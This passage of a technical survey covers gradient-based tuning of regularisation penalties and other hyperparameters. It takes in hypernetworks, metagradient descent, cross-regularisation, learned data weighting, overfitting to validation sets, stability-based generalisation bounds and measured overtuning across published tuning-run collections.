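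Shaban and colleagues prefer conjugate gradient only when the weights have converged, because the implicit formula can give the wrong direction if training stops early. Lorraine and colleagues compared the approximations on a small linear network where they could compute the exact hypergradient. Conjugate gradient came closer to the exact hypergradient in distance, but the Neumann series matched the direction better after enough steps. In the image-distortion experiment, conjugate gradient was unstable and did no better than the one-step method.

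A hypernetwork takes λ as input and outputs a full set of weights. Developers train it to reduce the penalised training loss at many values of λ, then differentiate its output, so they need neither a matrix inverse nor a record of training. Its errors carry over into the hypergradient. In the one-weight example, the fitted weight is 3/(1 + λ), which has a slope of −3 at λ = 0 and −0.75 at λ = 1, but a straight line through those two points has a slope of −1.5. A linear hypernetwork also needs memory equal to one copy of the weights for each penalty. Self-tuning networks need less memory because they pass the penalties through a narrow layer.

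The memory costs, from Shaban and colleagues and Lorraine and colleagues, are as follows, for T training steps:

| Method | What it approximates | Extra memory, in copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling, backwards | nothing | T |
| Unrolling with checkpoints | nothing | about √T |
| Unrolling, forwards | nothing | one per penalty |
| Truncated unrolling | ignores all but the last K steps | K |
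| Neumann series | stops after K terms, all at the current weights | a few |
| Conjugate gradient | stops before the linear system is fully solved | a few |
| Linear hypernetwork | replaces training with a learned prediction | one per penalty |

### Early results on a language model

In 2019, Lorraine and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that these approximations work beyond small models. They tuned a recurrent network, an older type of language model, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point, so lower is better. They took the figures for the first four methods from earlier work on self-tuning networks.

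| Method | Settings tuned | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity | Time (thousand seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 7 | 97.32 | 94.58 | 100 |
| Random search | 7 | 84.81 | 81.46 | 100 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 7 | 72.13 | 69.29 | 100 |
| Self-tuning network | 7 | 70.30 | 67.68 | 25 |
| New starting values, no tuning | 0 | 75.72 | 71.91 | 18.5 |
| Gradient tuning | 7 | 69.22 | 66.40 | 18.5 |
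| Gradient tuning | 1.69 million | 68.18 | 66.14 | 18.5 |

Gradient tuning accounts for only part of the improvement over random search, because Lorraine and colleagues also started with higher dropout rates. With those rates, the model beat random search by almost ten points before any tuning. Gradient tuning of seven settings then lowered test perplexity by another 5.5 points. Tuning 1.69 million settings instead of seven lowered validation perplexity by a further 1.04 points but test perplexity by only 0.26. Five of the seven settings were forms of dropout and two were penalties on the network's internal outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about penalties on the weights.

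Clarke and colleagues tested weight penalties more directly. They started from random values of the penalty, the learning rate and the momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next), then tuned only the penalty, using the method of Lorraine and colleagues. On small tabular data sets, the results were indistinguishable from leaving all three settings at their random values. For example, on a data set about the energy use of buildings, the average test error was 24 with or without tuning. Clarke and colleagues suggested that a good penalty cannot make up for a bad learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, however, tuning the penalty alone lowered the average test loss from 1.90 to 1.41.

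Extending the method to tune all three settings reduced the average error on the energy data to 0.96, but training took two to three times as long as usual. The best of 200 untuned random starts had an error of 0.124, almost as good as the best tuned run's 0.112. Gradient tuning mainly helped runs with poor starting values, as Luketina and colleagues had also found.

### Metagradient descent

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) return to full unrolling. They compute exact gradients, which they call metagradients, with respect to any continuous feature of training, including the weight of each training example. Hypergradients for penalties are a special case.

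Their algorithm, REPLAY, applies checkpointing repeatedly. It divides training into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. When the backward pass reaches a segment, REPLAY divides that segment in the same way. For T training steps, memory grows with k·log_k(T), and the total computation includes 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With k = 10 and 10,000 steps, that is about 40 saved states and five training runs. Maclaurin and colleagues had avoided saving states by running training in reverse, but Engstrom and colleagues note that many training algorithms are not reversible and that rounding errors cause trouble in those that are.

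An exact gradient is useless if it changes abruptly from one setting to the next. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite gradients with ordinary training routines, so they looked for "metasmooth" routines, in which nearby settings have similar gradients. To measure metasmoothness, they train three models at equally spaced settings along a random direction. They check whether each weight changes in the same direction from the second model to the third as it did from the first to the second. They then average the agreement into a score from −1 to 1, giving more importance to weights that change more.

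For a small image classifier, wider layers, a different placement of the normalisation layers and a scaled-down final output all made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. The settings varied in this test were the pixels of 1,000 training images, so the same changes may not make training smooth when the settings are penalties.

Most of their applications concerned training data. They chose examples for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion weights. This raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on a reasoning benchmark and 1.3 on a knowledge benchmark, compared with using all the data. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller number of added ones, so the experiment did not train all two billion weights. They also saw signs of overfitting after adjusting 270,679 example counts to suit a handful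 of target examples. In a test of deliberate sabotage, altering 2.5 per cent of the training images cut a classifier's accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent, while the best earlier attack cut it only to 91 per cent.

The benefit was smaller for ordinary hyperparameters. Fifty steps of metagradient descent found a learning-rate schedule as good as the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a grid search, but a grid search can run on many machines at once, while metagradient steps must run one after another. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using their method for small numbers of hyperparameters, and leave tuning a separate weight decay for each layer of a language model to future work.

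### Cross-regularisation

*Cross-regularization* (Brito, 2025) removes λ and tunes the size of the weights directly, which avoids the hypergradient. Brito writes the weights as w = ρθ, where ρ is their size and the unit vector θ is their direction. Gradient steps alternate between updating θ on training data and ρ on validation data. Unlike λ, ρ appears directly in the validation loss, so its gradient requires no matrix inverse or unrolling.

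This shortcut gives the validation data more direct control over the model. In the one-weight example, ρ is the weight's magnitude, so the method trains the weight on the validation data. If the validation target were 4 instead of 2, ρ would rise to 4. Tuning λ could produce that weight only with a negative penalty.

Brito states a theorem that the method reaches the same weights as ridge regression with the best λ. The alternating updates do not guarantee this in general, because they hold θ fixed while adjusting ρ, even though the best direction depends on the size. For example, suppose the training loss is ½(a − 1)² + 0.05(b − 1)² and the validation loss is ½(a − 1)² + ½b². The best λ is about 0.32, with a validation loss of 0.058. The alternating updates settle on the weights for λ = 0.18, with a validation loss of 0.076.

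For neural networks, Brito tuned noise instead of weight size. During training, each layer adds random noise to its normalised values, and validation gradients set the amount for each layer. On CIFAR-10, a 16-layer network reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.0 per cent for the baseline. Population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and copies settings from the better ones, did equally well but took about ten times the computation. Updating the noise every 30 steps added about 10 per cent to training time. Brito's accuracy is still well below the 92.4 per cent that Engstrom and colleagues obtained on the same data with a short standard training run.

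Brito also measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The error was 0.038, compared with 0.163 for an uncalibrated model and 0.030 for five networks combined. Using validation gradients to set how far to shift and rotate the training images raised test accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 82.8 to 86.3 per cent. All these experiments used small image networks with few regularisation settings.

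### Why learned data weights are hard to train

One-step gradients are still commonly used to learn how much to weight each training example. In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, Du, Zhao and Li (2026) asked why this often works less well than expected. They trained image classifiers on a mix of real and synthetic images while a second network, tuned on the validation loss, weighted each image.

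The second network's gradients were very noisy, with a signal-to-noise ratio (the average gradient relative to its variation between batches) about a tenth of the classifier's. Du and colleagues traced this partly to competition between examples. An example gains weight if its training gradient matches the validation gradient better than the weighted average does. As it gains weight, it raises that average, which makes it harder for other examples to gain. If the matches never changed, one example would end up with all the weight. In practice, a single image took between a twentieth and a quarter of the total weight in batches of 64 or 256, so the gradient depended heavily on which image that was.

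Larger batches reduced the noise but were not enough by themselves. Average accuracy was 68.3 per cent without any weighting and 68.2 per cent when the second network was given only raw images in batches of 1,024. When it was instead given information such as how close each image was to the validation images, accuracy was 71.0 per cent with batches of 64 and 73.8 per cent with batches of 1,024. The best rival method reached 70.9 per cent. On three of the data sets, cutting the validation set to five examples per class lowered average accuracy from 65.4 to 61.5 per cent.

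Penalties do not have to sum to a fixed total, so they need not collapse in this way. But one-step penalty tuning also compares gradients from small batches of training and validation data, and noise in those gradients can push λ in the wrong direction even when truncation would not.

### How developers set penalties in large training runs

Published research suggests that language-model developers choose penalties using sweeps and scaling rules rather than hypergradients. Frontier developers reveal little about how they make this choice, so some may use hypergradients privately. But Engstrom and colleagues left the idea to future work in 2025, which suggests that it was not established practice.

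*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used a small grid search to compare weight decays of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, with 0.1 as the standard value. A weight decay of 0.5 usually gave better results at every training length except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A gradient computed over only a short stretch of training could therefore favour a weight decay that is too strong for the full run.

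Scaling rules extrapolate hyperparameters from smaller runs, which is useful when the largest run takes too much compute to repeat. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) derives such rules for weight decay and batch size. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) cites it among several works on scaling hyperparameters. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) examines how weight decay affects whether a learning rate tuned on a small model also suits a larger one.

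Setting separate penalties for different parts of a model does not require gradients, even though this is where they should have the greatest advantage. *AlphaDecay* (2025) gives each module of a language model its own weight decay, based on a statistical property of that module's weight matrix. It had lower validation perplexity than a uniform weight decay at all three base values tested and at every model size.

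AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights directly at each step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. So the implicit formula for a penalised loss does not apply to the weights it produces, although unrolling and the extended method of Clarke and colleagues still do.

Even the exact hypergradient of the pretraining validation loss could lead to a λ that is too low for a model that developers intend to fine-tune. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay during pretraining makes language models gain more from later fine-tuning. Some models that performed worse after pretraining performed better after fine-tuning.

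## How tuning penalties fits the validation set

Even with an exact hypergradient, tuning fits λ to a finite sample of validation examples. In the one-weight example, the training loss is ½(w − 3)², the validation loss is ½(w − 2)² and the fitted weight is 3/(1 + λ). Suppose the loss on fresh data is ½(w − 1.5)², and chance variation in the validation examples moved the minimum to w = 2. Tuning then chooses λ = 0.5, although λ = 1 would be best. At λ = 0.5 the validation loss is zero, but the loss on fresh data is 0.125 higher than at λ = 1.

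A search that starts from a strong penalty goes through these values:

| λ | Fitted weight | Validation loss | Loss on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.781 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.76 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.125 |

The validation loss and the loss on fresh data both fall as the search lowers λ to 1. Below 1, the validation loss keeps falling but the loss on fresh data rises, so the search ends with a worse model than it had at λ = 1. This is called overtuning. A search that starts at λ = 0 ends at the same λ without overtuning, because every step lowers both losses as the fitted weight falls from 3 to 2. The validation loss falls steadily in both searches, so a developer who watches only that loss cannot tell which search is overtuning.

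### A separate penalty for every weight

The harm from validation noise stays small with a single λ, even in a large model, but it can grow in proportion to the number of weights when each weight has its own λ.

Suppose a model has p weights that do not interact. For weight j, the training loss is lowest at a_j and the validation loss at v_j, and all the losses have the same shape as in the one-weight example. The fitted weight is a_j/(1 + λ_j), which can take any value between a_j and zero. If v_j lies in that range, tuning moves the weight to v_j. If v_j lies beyond a_j, tuning sets λ_j to zero and leaves the weight at a_j. If v_j and a_j have opposite signs, λ_j grows without limit and the weight shrinks to zero.

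A weight that ends up equal to v_j has all the noise in v_j. If v_j is an average over m validation examples, its variance is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance from a single example. The expected excess loss is half this variance, which is σ²/(2m) for one such weight and pσ²/(2m) for p of them.

A shared λ multiplies all the a_j by one common factor. Only validation noise that looks like a change in this factor can affect the chosen λ, and the expected loss it adds is about σ²/(2m) in total, regardless of the number of weights. The loss from validation noise therefore scales as p/m with separate penalties and as 1/m with a shared one.

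For example, suppose we have 100 copies of the weight above, each with a training value of 3 and a true value of 1.5, and each validation value has a standard deviation of 0.5. Nearly all the validation values lie between 0 and 3, so separate penalties can shrink the weights to match them. The expected excess loss is about 12.5 with separate penalties and 0.125 with a shared one. We would need 100 times as many validation examples to bring the loss with separate penalties down to 0.125.

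Separate penalties do no good at all in this example because every weight needs the same shrinkage. They can be worthwhile when some weights should be zero and others should not. Suppose the training and validation sets are equally large and equally noisy. The expected losses per weight, in units of σ²/m, are then:

| True weight | Validation loss, no penalty | Validation loss, tuned | Excess loss on fresh data, no penalty | Excess loss on fresh data, tuned |
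|---|---|---|---|---|
| far from zero | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| zero | 1 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

For weights far from zero, tuning halves the validation loss but does not reduce the loss on fresh data. Each tuned weight is the smaller of two equally noisy estimates, and is on average no closer to the true weight than either one. When the true weight is zero, tuning removes about four fifths of the excess loss, because the two estimates often disagree in sign and the penalty then sets the weight to zero. This is consistent with the results of Larsen and colleagues in 1996, whose separate penalties worked well on data where seven of the ten inputs were irrelevant.

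The ban on negative penalties keeps each weight between zero and its training value, but tuning can still fit the validation set exactly within this range.

### Fifty million penalties and fifty images

In a neural network the weights do interact, so the p/m formula is only a guide. Lorraine and colleagues tested the extreme case by giving every weight its own weight decay and tuning all of these by gradient, using 50 training images and 50 validation images from CIFAR-10. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, this meant more than 50 million penalties, or about a million per validation image. The tuned network classified all the training and validation images correctly, but its test accuracy was much lower.

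They got the same result with smaller models and with MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. A linear classifier for MNIST has only 7,840 weights, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten digits, but tuning their penalties was enough for it to classify all 50 validation images correctly. They also took ten training sequences and ten validation sequences of text from the Penn Treebank and tuned a separate weight decay for each of a language model's 13,280,400 weights. The validation loss fell almost to zero.

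Lorraine and colleagues ran these experiments to show that their optimiser was powerful, and they succeeded. The results are weaker evidence about how much harm the extra penalties did, because a classifier trained on 50 images would do badly on the test set under any penalty, and the experiments had no comparison with a single shared λ. They do establish that a perfect validation score carries almost no information when there are this many penalties and this few examples.

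With more validation data, most of the improvement can carry over to test data. When Lorraine and colleagues tuned the 6,659 settings of their image-distortion network on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points and test accuracy by 2.0. In their large language-model experiment, however, going from seven settings to 1.69 million mainly improved the fit to the validation text.

### How much data to hold out

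The p/m argument implies that a developer who tunes many penalties should hold out more data. Lorraine and colleagues checked this with logistic regression on MNIST. They varied the share of data used for validation and tuned either one weight decay for the whole model or one for each weight. They measured test accuracy for the tuned model and again after retraining the weights from scratch on all the data with the tuned penalties fixed.

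With a single penalty, the usual practice of holding out about 10 per cent of the data worked well, and retraining on all the data afterwards made little difference. When each weight had its own penalty, the best validation share was much larger. Retraining then became essential, because a larger validation set leaves fewer examples for fitting the weights until the model is retrained.

However, a penalty tuned for a small training set is usually somewhat too strong when the model is retrained on a larger one, because more data leave less noise to suppress.

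### Stability on validation data

The p/m argument assumes that the search reaches the lowest possible validation loss. In practice, developers stop after some number of steps, and that number affects how closely λ fits the validation set. *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gave the first bound that includes the number of steps. It analysed unrolled differentiation in which training restarts after each change to the hyperparameters.

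The argument uses stability, meaning how little a procedure's result changes when one example in its data changes. A tuning procedure is β-stable on validation if, for every training set and every validation set, replacing one validation example changes the resulting model's expected loss on any given example by at most β. The expectation is over the procedure's own randomness, such as the order in which it draws examples.

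If a tuning procedure is β-stable, its expected validation gap is at most β. The validation gap is the chosen model's expected loss on fresh data minus its validation loss. To see why the bound holds, let z₁ be a validation example and z a fresh one from the same source. Because both are random draws from that source, tuning with z in place of z₁ and measuring the loss on z₁ gives the same expected loss as tuning with z₁ and measuring on z. The expected gap is therefore the expected difference between two losses on z₁, one for a model tuned without it and one for a model tuned with it. Their validation sets differ in one example, so by stability the difference is at most β.

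In the one-weight example, v is an average over m validation examples. Replacing one of them moves v by an amount proportional to 1/m, and the tuned weight moves by the same amount, so β is also proportional to 1/m.

### The bound for gradient tuning

The analysis of gradient search considers how far apart two searches can move when their validation sets differ in a single example. Bao and colleagues assume that each step uses one validation example, drawn at random. The two searches are identical until they draw the example that differs. With m validation examples, the chance of drawing it is 1/m at each step, so the chance that the searches have separated after T steps is at most T/m. Later steps can then push them further apart, but if the steps keep shrinking, a late separation grows little.

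Let the size of step t be at most c/t. Let s be the range of the loss, L its steepest slope with respect to the hyperparameters, and γ the fastest rate at which that slope can change. These measure the whole effect of the hyperparameters, including the effect that passes through the fitted weights. Provided c is at most s/(2L²), the bound is

β = (2cL²/m) · [((Ts/(2cL²))^κ − 1)/κ + 1]

where κ is approximately cγ/(cγ + 1), which is always below 1. The bound grows like T^κ/m. As κ approaches 1, it becomes simply sT/m, which is the range of the loss multiplied by the largest possible chance that the searches have separated.

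The number of penalties, p, affects the formula through L. If the penalties matter about equally, the slope with respect to all of them together is about √p times the slope for one, so L² is proportional to p. Adding penalties then either increases the bound or requires smaller steps.

The number of training steps K between updates of λ also matters, because longer training gives λ more influence over the weights. In general, the bound on L grows exponentially with K. It grows only in proportion to K if the training loss is convex, and stops growing if the loss is strongly convex. So longer training does not weaken the guarantee for ridge regression, as long as λ stays above some positive minimum.

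### Why neither gradient tuning nor search is always safer

Grid search and random search fix their candidates before looking at the validation data. Each candidate's validation loss differs from its expected loss by a chance amount of at most about s/(2√m), and choosing the lowest of T such losses favours the luckiest candidate. Bao and colleagues show that the expected validation gap is at most

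s · √(log T / (2m))

where log is the natural logarithm. With losses between 0 and 1, m = 1,000 and T = 100, this is √(4.605/2,000), or 0.048.

The search bound grows much more slowly with T than the gradient bound, but it also shrinks more slowly as m grows. Which is lower depends on both numbers. For illustration, the gradient bounds below use κ = ½ and 2cL² = s = 1, which reduces the formula to (2√T − 1)/m:

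| Validation examples (m) | Candidates or steps (T) | Bound for search | Bound for gradient tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.152 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.199 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

With 1,000 validation examples, the bound for gradient tuning is smaller than the bound for search up to about 900 steps. This crossover point depends heavily on κ. At κ = 0.9, the gradient bound is already larger than the search bound at 100 steps, where it is 0.070. Developers rarely know L or γ, so they cannot use these formulas to decide when to stop.

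A small validation gap also doesn't guarantee a good model. Search may have a small gap because it never finds a setting with a low validation loss. For random search with T candidates over d hyperparameters, each between 0 and 1, Bao and colleagues prove that the expected validation loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most L√d/T^(1/d). With 100 candidates, this bound is 0.01L for one hyperparameter and about 2L for ten. Search may do better than the bound in ten dimensions, but their experiments suggest that it does badly in very high dimensions.

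### Experiments with gradient tuning and search

Bao and colleagues compared gradient tuning with random search on two tasks. In the first, the hyperparameters were the roughly 200,000 weights of a network's first layer, tuned on the validation loss while ordinary training fitted the remaining layers. This task used 500 training, 100 validation and 1,000 test images of handwritten characters from Omniglot, which covers many alphabets. In the second task, the hyperparameters were the importance weights of 2,000 MNIST training images, about half of which had wrong labels. This task used 200 validation images and 1,000 test images.

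In both tasks, gradient tuning overfitted the validation set when K and T were large. The validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose. With very small values, such as one training step per update, it underfitted. With a lower learning rate for the weights in the second task, overfitting appeared only at K = 1,024. This matches the theory, because smaller training steps give the hyperparameters less influence per step.

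Random search showed no overfitting on either task, but its validation loss was clearly higher and its test loss generally worse. On the Omniglot task, even 10,000 random candidates did not clearly lower the validation loss. In the second task, Bao and colleagues also varied the number of validation examples, m, from 10 to 1,000 and found that the gap for random search was roughly proportional to 1/√m, in line with the bound.

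Search did better than gradient tuning in an experiment with few hyperparameters. Bao and colleagues tuned four hyperparameters on an artificial regression problem with two inputs, using ten training examples and two validation examples. After 1,000 steps, the two methods had similar validation losses, but gradient tuning had overfitted much more and had the higher test loss. It could overfit with only four hyperparameters because that was still twice the number of validation examples. This is one toy problem, but in it gradient tuning lacked its main advantage, which is reaching validation losses that search cannot.

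The experiments support the direction of the effect that the bound predicts more than its size. When K is large, the bound on L is very large and κ is almost 1, so the overall bound is close to sT/m. With 100 validation images, the overall bound exceeds the whole range of the loss after 100 steps and no longer guarantees anything. The experiments also didn't use penalties as hyperparameters. The weights of a first layer can encode far more about 100 images than the same number of penalties could, because a penalty can only shrink a weight that training has already fitted.

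### What the bounds leave out

The analysis assumes a bounded loss, but the usual classification loss has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Bao and colleagues reply that the loss is bounded if the weights and inputs are. This is true, but s can then be very large, and the search bound grows in proportion to it.

They also assume steps that shrink like 1/t, while developers often keep the step size constant. Bao and colleagues derived a bound for constant steps that each use the whole validation set, but it grows exponentially with T. If αγ is 0.01, where α is the step size, the bound contains the factor 1.01^T, about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. They did not analyse implicit differentiation, but they expected the same approach to work for it.

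Most of the results also concern averages over many possible validation sets, whereas a developer has only one. For steps that use the whole validation set, Bao and colleagues gave a bound that holds with high probability for a single set, but it includes a term of order β√m, which does not shrink if β shrinks only like 1/√m. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2022) replaced this term with one of order β log m, which does shrink in that case.

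### Bounds for implicit differentiation

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Generalization Capabilities of AID-based Bi-level Optimization*, extended the stability argument to approximate implicit differentiation. This is harder because the method doesn't restart training after each update, so the current weights depend on every earlier λ and a changed validation example can affect the search by several routes. They compare the searches with and without that change, and bound the differences in the hyperparameters, the weights, the approximate solution of the linear system and the running average of past hypergradients. With losses between 0 and 1 and steps that shrink like 1/t, the resulting bound is again of order T^q/m, with q below 1.

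They require the training loss to be strongly convex in the weights, which covers ridge regression but not neural networks. They do not require the outer problem to be convex, because even for ridge regression the validation loss is not a convex function of λ. Their comparison with unrolled differentiation is uneven. It appears to favour their method because their q does not approach 1 as the number of inner steps grows, but under strong convexity the bound of Bao and colleagues does not grow with the number of training steps either.

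With shrinking steps, the guarantee on how close the search comes to a minimum improves only as 1/log T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the remaining error therefore requires squaring T, for example from 1,000 to a million. Constant steps converge faster but also fit the validation set faster. Chen and colleagues conclude that shrinking steps have the better guarantee at equal accuracy on the outer problem.

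Their experiments are consistent with this. In one, they tuned the importance of 5,000 MNIST training images, half of them with random labels, using 100 or 200 validation images. The network reached 100 per cent validation accuracy, but test accuracy was noticeably lower. Doubling the validation set or shrinking the steps raised test accuracy. Shrinking the steps also raised it when they tuned the mixture of nine sources of clothing images using 100 validation images. Both experiments used a small neural network, to which the theorem does not apply.

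### Bounds that do not cover penalties

Ding and colleagues had also removed the need to restart training two years earlier, for a wider range of problems. When both levels are strongly convex and the search alternates between single updates of the weights and the hyperparameters, their bound is of order 1/m however long the search runs. When neither level is convex, the bound again grows as T raised to a power below 1.

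These results do not apply to penalty tuning. The algorithms Ding and colleagues analyse update the hyperparameters using only the direct term, which is the gradient of the outer loss with the weights held fixed. This term is zero for a penalty because the validation loss depends on λ only through the weights, so λ would never move. The strongly convex case also requires the validation loss to curve upwards as λ changes with the weights held fixed, which is impossible for the same reason. They leave approximate hypergradients to future work.

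They also argue that the proof by Bao and colleagues is flawed because it treats the fitted weights as independent of λ. This objection seems mistaken, since the theorem's assumptions concern the loss as a function of λ, including how the weights respond to λ, and Bao and colleagues use the chain rule to derive how that response affects L and γ.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, dropped the assumption of a bounded loss. Instead of the largest possible change in the loss, they measure how far the tuned hyperparameters and weights move, averaged over replacing each validation example in turn. If β² bounds the average squared movement, and the loss is smooth and never negative, the expected validation gap is at most

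√(2ℓR) · β + ℓβ²/2

where R is the expected validation loss of the tuned model and ℓ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. This holds for any tuning procedure, including one for penalties. A low validation loss makes the first term small, but that is reassuring only if β is small as well. With a million penalties per validation image, R can be almost zero while a single changed image moves many of the weights, and the second term then dominates.

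Zhang and colleagues bound β itself, but they analyse the same kind of update as Ding and colleagues, so their bound has the same problem for penalties. Bao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give bounds that do cover penalties, but with constant step sizes both bounds can grow exponentially with the length of the search. A developer who tunes a large network this way has to measure the validation gap on a test set.

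## How often validation loss picks the wrong penalty

When a search keeps the candidate with the best validation score, that score is too good on average, whether or not the search uses gradients. The size of this bias depends on the number of candidates and on how similar their mistakes are.

Suppose 100 values of λ all give classifiers with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and we score each classifier on 1,000 validation examples. The standard deviation of one score is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by about 2.4 points on average. The gap is 1.5 points with ten candidates and 3.1 with 1,000. With 100 candidates and 10,000 validation examples, it would be 0.75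 points.

Neighbouring values of λ give similar weights, however, so their classifiers make many of the same mistakes. Chance in the choice of validation examples therefore tends to raise or lower their scores together, and this shared effect gives no candidate an advantage. With two independent classifiers of 90 per cent accuracy, one would be right and the other wrong on 18 per cent of examples. If any two of the 100 classifiers differ on only 2 per cent, the overstatement is a third as large, about 0.8 points.

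This bias does no harm when the candidates are equally good. Suppose instead that one classifier has a true accuracy of 90 per cent and another 90.5. The chance that validation prefers the worse one is approximately:

| Validation examples | Independent mistakes | Classifiers differ on 2% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 0.02% |

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) is the best-known early warning that validation loss can pick the wrong penalty. Cawley and Talbot argued that low variance in a validation score matters at least as much as lack of bias, the property researchers had usually wanted, because a search can choose settings that score well by chance. On synthetic data, they showed validation performance improving while test performance got worse. Their evidence from real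 data was thinner. It included a case in which a model with a separate setting for each input beat a model with one shared setting on validation data but did worse on test data.

### Measuring overtuning

Fifteen years later, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens. At any point in a search, the current choice is the candidate with the lowest validation loss so far. They define overtuning by comparing the current choice with all the choices up to that point, using the loss on fresh data:

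overtuning = loss of the current choice − lowest loss of any choice so far

To compare different tasks, they divide this by the most that the search had gained:

relative overtuning = overtuning / (loss of the first choice − lowest loss of any choice so far)

In the earlier one-weight search that started at λ = 3, the loss on fresh data fell from 0.281 to 0 and then rose to 0.125. The overtuning is 0.125 and the relative overtuning is 0.44, so the search lost 44 per cent of its gain. If the search had started at λ = 2, where the loss is 0.125, the relative overtuning would be 1 and the whole gain would be lost. A relative overtuning above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first one, which Schneider and colleagues call severe overtuning.

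A search can have a validation gap without overtuning, because the ranking of candidates may still be correct. It can also have zero overtuning and still fail to select the best candidate it tried, because the definition ignores candidates that never had the lowest validation loss. Schneider and colleagues use a separate measure, test regret, to compare the final choice with every candidate.

They also warn against judging a search method by overtuning alone. In their example, one method tries a single setting and ends with a test error of 0.35. Another tries ten settings and ends at 0.22, having passed over an earlier choice with an error of 0.20. Only the second method overtuned, but it produced the better model.

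### Results from seven collections of tuning runs

Schneider and colleagues applied these definitions to seven published collections of tuning runs (FCNet, LCBench, PD1, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo and reshuffling). The runs in the main analysis used random search or a fixed grid from which one can simulate it. The runs tuned many kinds of hyperparameter besides penalties.

| Collection | Models and data | Settings per run | Overtuning |
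|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | small neural networks, 4 regression data sets | 62,208 | almost none |
| LCBench | neural networks, 35 classification data sets | 2,000 | minimal |
| PD1 | deep networks, 18 tasks | at least 1,300 | minimal |
| WDTB | tree-based models and neural networks, 45 data sets | about 400 | most for classification scored by accuracy |
| TabZilla | many model types, 176 classification data sets | about 29 | more with two classes than with several |
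| TabRepo | nine model types, 175 data sets | at least 30 | in over half of runs, severe in over 15% |
| reshuffling | four model types, 10 two-class data sets | 500 | in over half of runs, severe in over 15% |

The collection with by far the longest runs had almost no overtuning, so the number of settings tried cannot be the main reason overtuning varies between collections.

Across all the collections, about 60 per cent of runs had no overtuning. About 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of their gain, and about 10 per cent had severe overtuning. These figures exclude the about 38.5 per cent of runs in which no choice improved on the first one's test score by at least 0.001, because dividing by such a small gain gives meaningless ratios.

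The excluded runs include any in which every later choice was worse than the first, so the 10 per cent figure may understate how often a search ends with a worse model than it started with. But "severe" refers to the share of the gain lost, and the loss itself can be small. A search that raises test accuracy from 90.0 to 90.2 per cent and ends at 89.9 has a relative overtuning of 1.5, although it lost only 0.3 points.

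Noise in the test scores also creates some apparent overtuning. In a random search over 500 settings, about seven on average become the best so far on validation. If the last few of these are equally good, one of them will often score slightly better than the final choice on a finite test set by chance. The 40 per cent of runs with at least some overtuning therefore probably include some in which the final choice was no worse than the earlier ones.

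### What makes overtuning more likely

To separate the causes, Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random-search runs from the reshuffling collection. These runs covered every combination of four model types, three metrics, three data sizes and four ways of splitting the data. The table converts their coefficients into odds:

| Change | Odds of any overtuning, multiplied by |
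|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times | 0.62 |
| Logistic loss instead of accuracy | 1.25 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.06 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | 3.3 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | 3.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.0 |

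More data and repeated cross-validation made overtuning smaller when it occurred. Overtuning was slightly more frequent with the logistic loss than with accuracy, but much smaller. This is encouraging for gradient tuning, which needs a smooth loss like the logistic loss.

The elastic net is a linear model with an absolute and a squared penalty, so it is the closest of the four to the penalty tuning discussed so far. It overtuned least, but Schneider and colleagues cite a 2021 workshop paper by Makarova and colleagues, who tuned three kinds of model on 19 data sets and found that the elastic net's test performance often declined as tuning went on.

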